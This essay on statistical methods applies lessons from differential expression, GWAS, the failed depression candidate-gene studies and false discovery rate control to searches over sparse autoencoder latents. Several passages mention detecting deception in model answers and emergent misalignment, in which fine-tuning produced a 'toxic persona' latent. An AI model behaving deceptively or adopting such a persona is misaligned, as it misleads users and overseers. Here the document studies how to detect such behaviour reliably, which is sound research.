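# What interpretability can learn from differential expression and gene set enrichment statistics

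## Searching thousands of genes and thousands of features

Differential expression analysis uses statistical methods to find genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples, such as tumours and healthy tissue. Gene set enrichment analysis then tests whether genes that share a known function appear among those results more often than chance would explain. Biologists developed both once their instruments could measure thousands of genes in one experiment, and over the following decades they learned how easily a search of that size produces false findings.

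Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, now involves a similar search. Researchers break a network's internal activity into tens of thousands of components, compare two kinds of text or two versions of a model, and report the components that differ most. Much of the statistics they need already exists in genomics, but how much they can borrow depends on how similar the two searches are.

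### Genes, samples and variants

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can copy into RNA. For protein-coding genes, the cell then translates the RNA into a protein. Biologists call this process gene expression, and they measure a gene's activity by the amount of RNA from it. Nearly all cells in a body carry the same DNA, so a liver cell differs from a neuron mainly in which genes it expresses and how strongly. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, though the exact number is still in dispute. *The state of the human coding gene catalogues* (Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress, 2025) merged the three main reference catalogues and counted 21,871 genes, of which 19,268 appear in all three.

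Researchers usually measure expression with RNA sequencing, which *From bench to bytes* (Dawadi, Pokharel and colleagues, 2025) explains for beginners. A laboratory extracts the RNA from a sample, converts it into DNA, which is more stable, and runs the fragments through a sequencer that reads millions of short sequences. Software matches each sequence to the gene it came from and counts the matches, producing a table with one row per gene and one column per sample. In the guide's worked example, the nine columns are three samples of normal colon, three colorectal tumours and three liver metastases. A sample with more sequences in total has higher counts for every gene, so the analyst first corrects for that difference. A program then tests each gene for a difference between the groups, which makes about 20,000 tests.

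The table usually has far more rows (genes) than columns (samples). *Replicability of bulk RNA-Seq differential expression and enrichment analysis results* (Degen and Medo, 2025) cites a survey of 100 randomly chosen experiments with human samples, about half of which had six or fewer samples per condition. For non-human samples, the share was 90%. A newer variant of the method, single-cell sequencing, counts RNA in each cell separately, so one donor can contribute thousands of columns.

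A genome-wide association study applies the same idea to DNA. People's genomes differ at millions of positions, mostly by a single letter. For each of hundreds of thousands or millions of these variants, researchers test whether people who carry more copies tend to have more of some trait, or a higher rate of some disease, after adjusting for age, sex and ancestry. Because children tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, the associated variants come in correlated blocks, and the association alone rarely shows which variant in a block affects the trait or disease.

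Genome-wide association studies (GWAS) are far larger than expression studies. *15 years of GWAS discovery* (Abdellaoui, Yengo and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of height with over 5 million participants. In people of European ancestry, about 12,000 of the variants it found together explain 40% of the variation in height, so most individual variants have a tiny effect.

### What a single test reports

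Each of these tests starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, for example that a gene's average expression is the same in tumours as in healthy tissue. The analyst then computes a test statistic, which measures how far the data are from what the null hypothesis predicts. A common choice is the estimated difference divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error.

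The p-value turns this distance into a probability. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption of the analysis were correct, including the null hypothesis. The paper stresses the word "every". One of the assumptions is that nobody picked the result for presentation because its p-value was small, but picking such results is the purpose of a search through thousands of genes.

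Many people misread a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this and related misreadings in every group, including statistics teachers.

The effect size is a separate quantity that measures how big the difference is. In expression studies it is usually the log2 fold change, where +1 means expression doubles and −1 means it halves. Suppose a gene has a log2 fold change of 1 with a standard error of 0.4. The test statistic is 2.5, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.012. A second gene with a log2 fold change of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.02 has the same test statistic and p-value, but its expression rises by only 3.5%. With enough samples, a difference too small to matter can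 still pass the test.

Power is the probability, calculated before the study, that a test will reject the null hypothesis if an effect of a given size is real. It grows with the number of samples and the size of the effect. Earlier work that Degen and Medo review suggests that an expression study needs around ten samples per condition to reach 80% power, though this varies a lot between data sets, and many studies have fewer. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even if two studies each have 80% power to detect a real effect, both will reach p ≤ 0.05 only 64% of the time. In about one case out of three, only one will reach it, and the two studies will seem to disagree.

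### Sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as an activation vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Individual positions in this list are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature has its own direction in activation space and only a few features are present at a time.

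A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It approximates each activation vector by a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give the standard form in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \, \mathbf{d}_j, \qquad z_j \geq 0$$

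Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector for one token, $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the $j$-th direction in the dictionary, $z_j$ is how strongly that direction is active on this token, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. Each pair of a direction and its activation is one latent. The SAE computes the activations from $\mathbf{x}$ itself, as $\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c})$, where $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are learned and $f$ keeps most of the results at zero. The simplest choice of $f$ replaces every negative number with zero. The standard training procedure minimizes

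$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1 \right]$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes activity in the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some newer SAEs drop the second term and fix the number of active latents directly.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and SAEs with 131,072 latents on Meta's Llama-3-8B. They set between 80 and 320 latents to be active on a typical token, which is less than half a percent of the latents in each Gemma SAE.

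Researchers hope that each latent will match a feature, a property that the model really represents, but training rewards only good reconstruction from few parts. Finding out what a latent responds to means reading the text that activates it, and with tens of thousands of latents, another language model usually does the reading. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical method. A language model is given ten random phrases that activate the latent and ten that do not, and is asked for a label that captures what the activating phrases share, such as "mentions of dogs". That label stays attached to the latent in every later analysis, even though it is a guess from about twenty examples. When it mattered which latents ranked highest, Jiang and colleagues had the top 200 relabelled to reduce the influence of bad labels.

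### Contrastive selection

To find a particular feature, researchers usually pick two sets of text, such as honest and deceptive answers, run both through the model and the SAE, and compute how much each latent's activity differs between the two sets. A person or a language model then reads the labels of the latents with the largest differences.

The measure of difference varies. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) first puts all latents on a common scale, by expressing each activation as a number of standard deviations from that latent's mean, and then takes the absolute difference in means between the two classes of text:

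$$\Delta_j = \left|\, \mathbb{E}[Z_j \mid Y=1] - \mathbb{E}[Z_j \mid Y=0] \,\right|$$

A regression on the top 16 to 256 latents then picks out the ones that best predict the class. Jiang and colleagues work with whole documents instead. For each latent, they compute the share of documents in each data set in which it is active, then subtract one share from the other. They used this method to compare the answers of xAI's Grok-4 with those of nine other models to the same thousand prompts. A language model turned the top latents into at most ten hypotheses, and a second pass checked each one against the answers. One of the hypotheses that passed was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often, by 20 percentage points.

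The two groups can also be two versions of one model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, studies models that behave badly in many contexts after fine-tuning (further training) on something narrow, such as incorrect advice. The researchers ran the same SAE on GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They named one latent found this way "toxic persona". *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adapts the procedure to compare a model fine-tuned on bad data with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain. It keeps the 200 latents with the largest rise and the 200 with the largest fall in each domain, and people then make the final choice by reading the latents' descriptions.

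These rankings all order latents by effect size and involve no p-value. Some latent always ranks first, even if the two groups do not differ.

Suppose we test each of an SAE's 32,768 latents for a difference between two sets of documents that do not differ systematically. When the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about 5% of the tests will give p below 0.05. That is 0.05 × 32,768, or about 1,638 false positives. The same calculation gives 1,000 false positives for 20,000 genes, which is why geneticists correct their p-values for the number of tests.

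Keeping only the top of the list does not solve the problem. If a researcher ranked the same 32,768 latents by their difference in standard errors and kept the top 200, all 200 would be roughly 2.7 or more standard errors from zero even with no real difference between the groups. Tested alone, each would have a p-value of about 0.006 or less. Each would also have a sensible label, because the label describes the text that activates the latent, not whether the two groups differ.

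### How the two searches line up

*Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, by the economist Carlson (2025), makes the connection to statistical testing explicit. It treats each latent as a hypothesis and each document as an observation, with the value 1 if the latent is active on any token of the document and 0 otherwise. A typical application has hundreds or thousands of documents and tens or hundreds of thousands of latents, so latents far outnumber documents, just as genes far outnumber samples in an expression study. The simplest test is also the same in both settings, a difference in means between two groups.

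The rest of the vocabulary can be matched in the same way, with some rows fitting better than others.

| Genomics | Search over latents | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Latent | Loose: shared catalogues fix the list of genes, while every SAE has its own dictionary |
| RNA count | Activation | Loose: a count reflects an amount of RNA, while the meaning of an activation's size is unclear |
| Donor | Document | Close if the documents have separate origins, loose if they share a template or an author |
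| Cell | Token | Close: one donor supplies many cells, and one document many tokens |
| Disease status | Type of text | Close |
| Disease status | Model version | Loose: each disease group has many donors, while a comparison of versions often has one model on each side |
| Gene set | Group of labelled latents | Loose: curators assemble gene sets from published biology, while groups of latents rest on automated labels |

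The first row is the loosest match, because a latent in one SAE has no guaranteed counterpart in another, even when both describe the same model. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which the outcome of training depended heavily on its settings and its random starting point. The gene catalogues that Maquedano and colleagues compared also still disagree on almost 12% of their entries, but two laboratories that measure the cancer gene MYC are measuring the same gene.

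When researchers compare model versions, the dictionary itself can also create differences. Some researchers train a crosscoder, a single dictionary for two models, and treat a latent as exclusive to one model if its vector is long for that model and short for the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that exclusive latents are active about ten times as often as shared ones. The same gap appeared in an artificial data set with 700 known factors when the dictionary had 1,024 latents. It vanished with 4,096 latents for 450 factors, so at least part of the gap can come from how the dictionary was trained rather than from the models.

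## Why candidate-gene findings failed to replicate, and what replicating a feature requires

Before laboratories could cheaply measure variants across the whole genome, geneticists had to choose which genes to study. They picked genes whose known biology made them plausible causes of a disease, then looked for associations, typically in samples of a few hundred people. This candidate-gene approach produced a very large literature on depression, and most of its positive findings were probably false.

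The same thing can happen in any search where researchers choose among many possibilities and trust a plausible story. Searches through SAE latents carry this risk, with the added problem that a latent, unlike a gene, may be missing from a second SAE.

### The serotonin transporter and depression

Serotonin is a chemical messenger in the brain, and many antidepressants act on it. The gene SLC6A4 encodes the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears serotonin from the gap between nerve cells. A repetitive stretch of DNA near the gene, called 5-HTTLPR, has a short version with 14 repeats and a long version with 16. Åslund and Nilsson (2018) explain in *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences* that the short version is associated with lower activity of the gene. This made the variant a sensible one to study, and Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019) note in *No Support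 for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* that it was also common and fairly easy to measure.

Early studies gave conflicting results on whether the short version raises the risk of depression. In 2003, Caspi and colleagues suggested that the results conflicted because the variant might matter mainly under stress. They reported that stressful life events raised the risk of depression more in people who carried the short version. By July 2018, this paper had more than 8,000 citations.

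Researchers then tried to settle the question with meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Åslund and Nilsson list several. Two early ones, of 5 and 14 studies, found no interaction between the variant and stress. One from 2014, of 81 studies, found an interaction (p = 0.0000009). A later one, with 51,449 participants, found a small interaction. Another group collected the original data from each participating study, 38,802 people in all, analysed them following a plan fixed in advance, and could not confirm Caspi's result.

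The rest of the field had similar problems. Flint and Kendler (2014), in *The Genetics of Major Depression*, found more than 1,500 papers on genetic association and depression, covering almost 200 genes. They found meta-analyses for 26 of these genes, seven of which had at least one significant result. The average odds ratio in the significant meta-analyses was 1.35, meaning that the variant multiplied the odds of depression by that amount. The largest genome-wide study at the time had about 90% power to detect an odds ratio of 1.2, but found none of these variants.

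### A test in 621,214 people

Border and colleagues carried out the most thorough test. They found 18 genes that at least ten papers had studied in connection with depression between 1991 and 2016. For 16 of these genes, research focused mainly on one variant. The team publicly registered its main analysis plan, then tested these variants in data from UK Biobank, a study of about half a million British volunteers, and from a consortium that pools psychiatric samples. Each analysis included between 62,138 and 443,264 participants.

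They used eight measures of depression, including lifetime diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes. They also tested whether childhood abuse, adult trauma, poverty or other stressors changed each variant's effect. The significance threshold was 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which is lenient because it does not correct for the many ways they tested each variant.

One variant, in the gene COMT, passed the threshold for one measure. Each copy changed the severity score by 1.7%, an effect that would take over 100,000 people to detect reliably. With 16 variants and up to eight measures each, chance would produce about 0.4 such results. No interaction with stress passed the threshold. For 5-HTTLPR, the smallest p-value in 32 interaction tests was 0.041. About 1.6 of 32 tests should fall below 0.05 by chance.

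The team also combined the evidence from all common variants in and around each gene, and found that the 18 candidates, as a set, were no more strongly associated with depression than all other genes. One candidate, DRD2, passed a genome-wide threshold in the consortium's data, but not in UK Biobank.

The large studies measured depression and stress well enough to detect a known cause, although defenders of the earlier findings argued that such studies measure both too crudely. In the same data, childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by a factor of 1.66, with a p-value around $10^{-225}$. Border and colleagues also ran simulations in which they replaced half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports with coin tosses. They still had almost 100% power to detect effects as large as the small studies would have needed to detect anything.

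Depression is still partly genetic, and twin studies put its heritability at about 37%. Matthew Keller, the senior author, said in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that many variants influence the disorder, each with a tiny effect.

### Why most of the positive results were false

Suppose researchers test 100,000 hypotheses and 1 in 1,000 is true. This share is the prior, the probability that a hypothesis is true before anyone tests it. With a power of 0.2, the tests detect 20 of the 100 true effects. With a threshold α of 0.05, they also give a positive result for 5% of the 99,900 false hypotheses, which is 4,995. Only 20 of the 5,015 positive results are true, or about 0.4%. In general:

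$$\text{share of positives that are true} = \frac{\text{power} \times \text{prior}}{\text{power} \times \text{prior} + \alpha\,(1 - \text{prior})}$$

Choosing candidate genes for biological reasons does not seem to have raised the prior much, since the chosen genes did no better than the rest of the genome. Even if 1 in 1,000 is too pessimistic, more than 20% of the hypotheses would have to be true, at the same power and threshold, for most positive results to be true.

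A better objection, which Flint and Kendler raise themselves, is that thousands of variants probably influence depression, so some candidates may well have a real effect. But those effects are so small that small studies have little power to detect them. The strongest signal in a genome-wide study of 135,458 people with depression and 344,901 without had an odds ratio of 1.044. Border and colleagues calculate that detecting it with 80% power, even at the lenient threshold of 0.05, takes about 34,100 people. In a review of 103 candidate-gene studies of interactions, the median sample was 345 people, which would give about 6% power to detect the same signal. That is barely more than the 5% chance of a positive result when there is no effect. When power equals α, a significant result leaves the prior probability of a real effect unchanged.

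The formula also assumes that researchers report every test. In the same review, 96% of the papers with a new finding reported a significant result, compared with 27% of the replication attempts. The replication attempts without significant results had larger samples than those with them. This suggests that small studies with negative results often went unpublished. Their absence may also explain why the meta-analyses disagreed. Pooling published studies cannot recover the missing ones and may only make a biased average look precise.

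Flexible analysis makes things worse by raising the real α. *Measurement Error Cannot Account for Failed Replications of Historic Candidate Gene-by-Environment Hypotheses* (2019), a reply to critics by Border and colleagues, describes how the hypotheses grew more complicated after each failure. In the 1990s the variants were supposed to affect depression directly, and in the 2000s only in combination with stress. Later, critics proposed that different kinds of stress have opposite effects.

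Åslund and Nilsson reported two-, three- and four-way interactions among 5-HTTLPR, good family relations, family adversity and sex in their own samples of 1,457 and 191 Swedish adolescents. They suggest that earlier studies disagreed because those studies ignored positive environments. That could be true, but these four factors allow seven interactions that involve the variant, or fourteen with two outcomes. If all fourteen effects were absent and the tests were independent, about half of such studies would still find at least one interaction with p below 0.05.

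### Testing every variant, and testing again

Genome-wide studies test every common variant they can measure or infer, instead of choosing genes in advance. They usually require a p-value below $5 \times 10^{-8}$. This is 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent tests involved in testing common variants across the genome.

In the example above, this threshold would reduce the expected number of false positives from 4,995 to 0.005. Power would also fall, because real effects would face the same stricter test. But even if only 1 in 1,000 true effects passed, about 95% of the positive results would be true. By the formula, a strict threshold is better when true effects are rare, and researchers can recover the lost power with more data.

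Collecting enough data took years. Flint and Kendler reviewed nine genome-wide studies of depression, the largest with 9,240 cases, and concluded that none had found a robust result. Research groups then pooled their samples, and by 2022 genome-wide studies had identified hundreds of regions of the genome associated with depression, according to *Major Depressive Disorder* (Kamran, Bibi and colleagues, 2022).

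The other change was routine replication. Genome-wide studies typically have a discovery stage, which screens the whole genome, and a replication stage, which tests the best variants in different people. Flint and Kendler describe a study that shows why a strict threshold is not enough. It started with 353 cases and reported a variant on chromosome 12 that passed the genome-wide threshold once more samples were added. No other genome-wide study found the variant, and Flint and Kendler judged it a likely false positive.

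A real effect can also fail to replicate because the test has low power. Border and colleagues took the 16 strongest results from the consortium's genome-wide study and tested them in UK Biobank, using the same threshold as for the candidate variants. Three passed. The median power was 14%, and given the power for each variant, they expected between two and seven to pass, so the result was consistent with all 16 being real.

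### Latents chosen by their labels

A search through an SAE starts more like a genome-wide study than a candidate-gene study, since it ranks every latent. A person then reads the labels of the top-ranked latents and picks the latents that fit a plausible story. OpenAI found its "toxic persona" latent through a search of this kind.

Suppose that 30 of an SAE's 32,768 latents have labels about lying, and a researcher ranks the latents by how much their activations differ between honest and deceptive answers. If the ranking were pure noise, the top 200 would still include at least one of the 30 about 17% of the time. If the researcher would also accept labels about secrecy, fraud, doubt or acting, there might be 300 suitable latents, and the chance would rise to 84%. The more labels the researcher would have accepted, the weaker the evidence from finding a match.

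Even a latent with a good label may be an accident of training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, automatically labelled the latents of two SAEs and tested how well each label predicted when its latent was active. One label, about definite articles and other common words in legal language, scored 0.91 out of 1, but the latent's closest available partner in the second SAE was a weakly related latent for punctuation and short connecting words. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that labels can score well even for an SAE trained on a network with random weights.

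### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose tested whether a latent still appears after a change that should not matter. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights.

Latents have no natural order, so number 5,000 in one SAE has no connection to number 5,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose matched them by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions agree:

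$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An algorithm pairs each latent with a unique partner to maximize the average similarity. They did this twice, once with the decoder vectors (the directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ that the SAE adds up) and once with the encoder vectors (the rows of $\mathbf{W}$ that determine when each latent is active). They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

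Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

The cut-off of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. But it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so two latents counted as "shared" can still differ considerably.

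Gerasimov and colleagues turned this comparison into a measurement for each latent. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2, took one as the reference, and calculated the share of the other $N = 95$ that contained a match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7 \right\}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}$ is the direction of latent $i$ in the reference SAE, and the term in braces counts as 1 if SAE $k$ has a latent close enough to that direction. The average was about 0.75. About 52% of the latents were stable (they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs), and about 10% were unstable (they reappeared in at most 5%). The labels of unstable latents more often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

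To see whether the unstable latents mattered, the team removed random samples of stable and unstable latents from the SAE's reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable latents because those are active less often. Removing the stable ones still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more.

This seems to suggest that researchers can rely on the latents that matter most, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence against that. In GPT-2 and four other models whose activation vectors point mostly in similar directions, the 50 most important latents recurred in only 5–11% of comparisons, compared with 47–63% for whole dictionaries. Both results can be right, since Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples, which show what typical latents do and could easily miss an exception among the most important ones. The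 low recurrence is a problem for contrastive selection, because researchers using it look at the top of a list.

### More consistent dictionaries

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a basic requirement for SAEs. They measure it by the average similarity of matched decoder vectors, and reached 0.80 on Pythia-160M with a TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token. This result conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's 42% than it appears to, because an average counts a similarity of 0.6 as a partial match, and because Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

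The 127 rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. A researcher looking for something rare, such as deception, should therefore expect less consistency than the overall average.

The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues got the best results from TopK and a close variant, while Paulo and Belrose found the older type, with a penalty on total activity, more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also found the older type more stable, but less accurate. Their comparison on GPT-2 included the following SAEs:

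| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

More training makes SAE latents more reproducible, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million already reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary is reproducible. In Gerasimov and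 colleagues' main setting, about 8% of the latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Researchers can also use differences between runs to build a more stable SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several runs, removed duplicates, and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it had far fewer unstable latents and explained almost as much variance as before. Researchers with only one SAE may still be able to identify its unstable latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used six statistics from a single run to predict which latents would be stable. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time.

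### Different dictionaries may both be right

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but should not be expected to give a complete list of the features the model really uses. If so, two dictionaries could divide the same activations differently and both be correct.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that a model represents along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. An SAE can cover such a shape with many latents that each respond to a small part of it. Suppose a model represents years along a curve. One SAE might have latents for the 1900s, 1910s and 1920s, while another divides the curve at 1905, 1915 and 1925. Few latents would match, though both SAEs would describe the same curve.

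Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. Their unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but together they spanned largely the same space in every run. In a simulation with known features, the SAEs almost perfectly recovered features that had their own direction, but when 20 features shared a two-dimensional plane, the individual latents changed from run to run.

Song and colleagues describe another harmless cause of disagreement between SAEs. They trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. Each SAE matched the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, each run had several good ways to represent the same feature.

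The same question applies to circuits, the small networks of components and connections that researchers extract from a model to explain one behaviour. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the extraction on 100 random resamples of the same data. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections.

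Changing the method had a larger effect. On a task about comparing years, two versions of the method produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with only three in common. Yet the circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on a similar share of inputs, 20% and 19%. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under resampling is above 0.8. They add that instability alone does not prove that several circuits are equally valid, since some of it may be noise that more data or better estimates would remove.

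Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that requires copying a sequence of tokens, and varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked specialized for rare or common tokens, but the supposedly specialized connections also helped with the other kinds of token. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the team trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, the test distinguished them, which shows that it can detect real differences.

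### What a replication of a feature could test

The closest equivalent to testing a genetic variant in new people is testing a latent from the same SAE on new text. If the latent was more active on deceptive answers in the first data set, it should also be more active on them in the second, with the direction of the difference and the threshold fixed beforehand. This test is easy to run and catches latents that reached the top of the list by chance, but it cannot show whether a latent exists outside that one SAE.

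To test that, researchers need SAEs trained with other seeds. Five extra runs are informative, because a latent that reappears only half the time would show up in all five just 3% of the time. A stronger test repeats the whole search in each new SAE and checks whether a matching latent again ranks near the top. As with the 16 genetic variants, the result has to be compared with a baseline. If the average latent reappears in 75% of runs, about five of 20 typical latents will be missing from a new SAE, even if all 20 describe something real. Agreement between SAEs also doesn't prove that a latent tracks deception, because if all the deceptive answers happen to be longer, every SAE can find a latent for length.

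If different dictionaries are equally valid, the replication should test something that does not depend on how an SAE divides up the space. One option is to check whether the selected latents from two runs span the same space. Another is to compare the latents' effects on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matches latents from different seeds and tests whether removing either latent in a pair has the same effect on the model's output. It recommends reporting how many pairs pass this test alongside how many have high cosine similarity. The transfer tests of Bayat Makou and colleagues serve the same purpose for circuits.

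These options also create a risk familiar from the history of 5-HTTLPR. A researcher whose latent does not reappear in a second SAE can say that the shared space is what matters, and if that differs too, that the effect on the output is what matters. Each claim is reasonable, but someone who moves from one to the next after each failure will nearly always find something that replicates. Border and colleagues avoided this by registering their variants, outcomes and threshold before looking at the data. A researcher can do the same with a latent by writing down, before training the second SAE, whether the claim is about a direction, a space or an effect, and what result would count against it.

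## Controlling the share of false discoveries

Fixing a claim in advance stops a researcher from changing it later, but testing thousands of latents at once still produces false positives. Genomics has several corrections for these, which differ in the kind of error they limit and in what they assume about correlations between tests. Those correlations cause most of the problems when researchers apply the corrections to SAEs. Every correction also requires valid p-values or test statistics, and obtaining them is a separate problem.

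### Two error rates

Suppose a researcher tests $m$ null hypotheses and rejects $R$ of them. Each rejection is a discovery, and it is a false discovery if the null hypothesis was true. Let $V$ be the number of false discoveries, which the researcher never sees. The two main error rates are:

$$\text{FWER} = P(V \geq 1), \qquad \text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,\,1)}\right]$$

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false discovery. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of discoveries that are false, where the share counts as zero if there are no discoveries. A list of 100 discoveries with about five false ones has an FDR near 5%, but it almost certainly contains at least one false one.

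Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the FDR as a better target than the family-wise error rate for many problems. They showed that the two rates are equal when every null hypothesis is true, because any discovery is then false and the share of false discoveries can only be 0 or 1. When some effects are real, the FDR is usually lower, so a method that limits only the FDR can keep more results.

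### Ten p-values, several answers

The table applies four corrections to the same ten p-values at a level of 0.1. The first three compare each p-value with a cut-off, and the last column gives a q-value to compare with 0.1.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Benjamini-Yekutieli cut-off | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
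| 2 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.024 | 0.114 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.027 | 0.200 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.031 | 0.267 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.360 |

Without correction, six p-values fall below 0.1. The Bonferroni correction divides this level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.1/10 = 0.01, and two p-values pass. It limits the FWER whatever the correlations between the tests, because ten tests that each have at most a 1% chance of a false discovery have at most a 10% chance of producing at least one.

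The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m}\, q$$

where $q$ is the target FDR. It then keeps that result and every result with a smaller p-value. In the example, the fifth p-value passes (0.048 ≤ 0.05) and all later ones fail, so the procedure keeps five.

The rule comes from estimating what share of the list is false. If all ten null hypotheses were true, about 10 × 0.048 = 0.48 p-values would fall at or below 0.048. Five did, so an estimated 0.48/5, or 9.6%, of the list is false. Adding the sixth result would raise the estimate to 0.9/6, or 15%, above the target.

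This estimate treats all ten null hypotheses as true, which is too pessimistic if many effects are real. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, proposed a measure called the q-value, which uses an estimate of the share of true null hypotheses, $\hat{\pi}_0$:

$$q_{(i)} = \min_{j \geq i} \frac{m\, \hat{\pi}_0\, p_{(j)}}{j}$$

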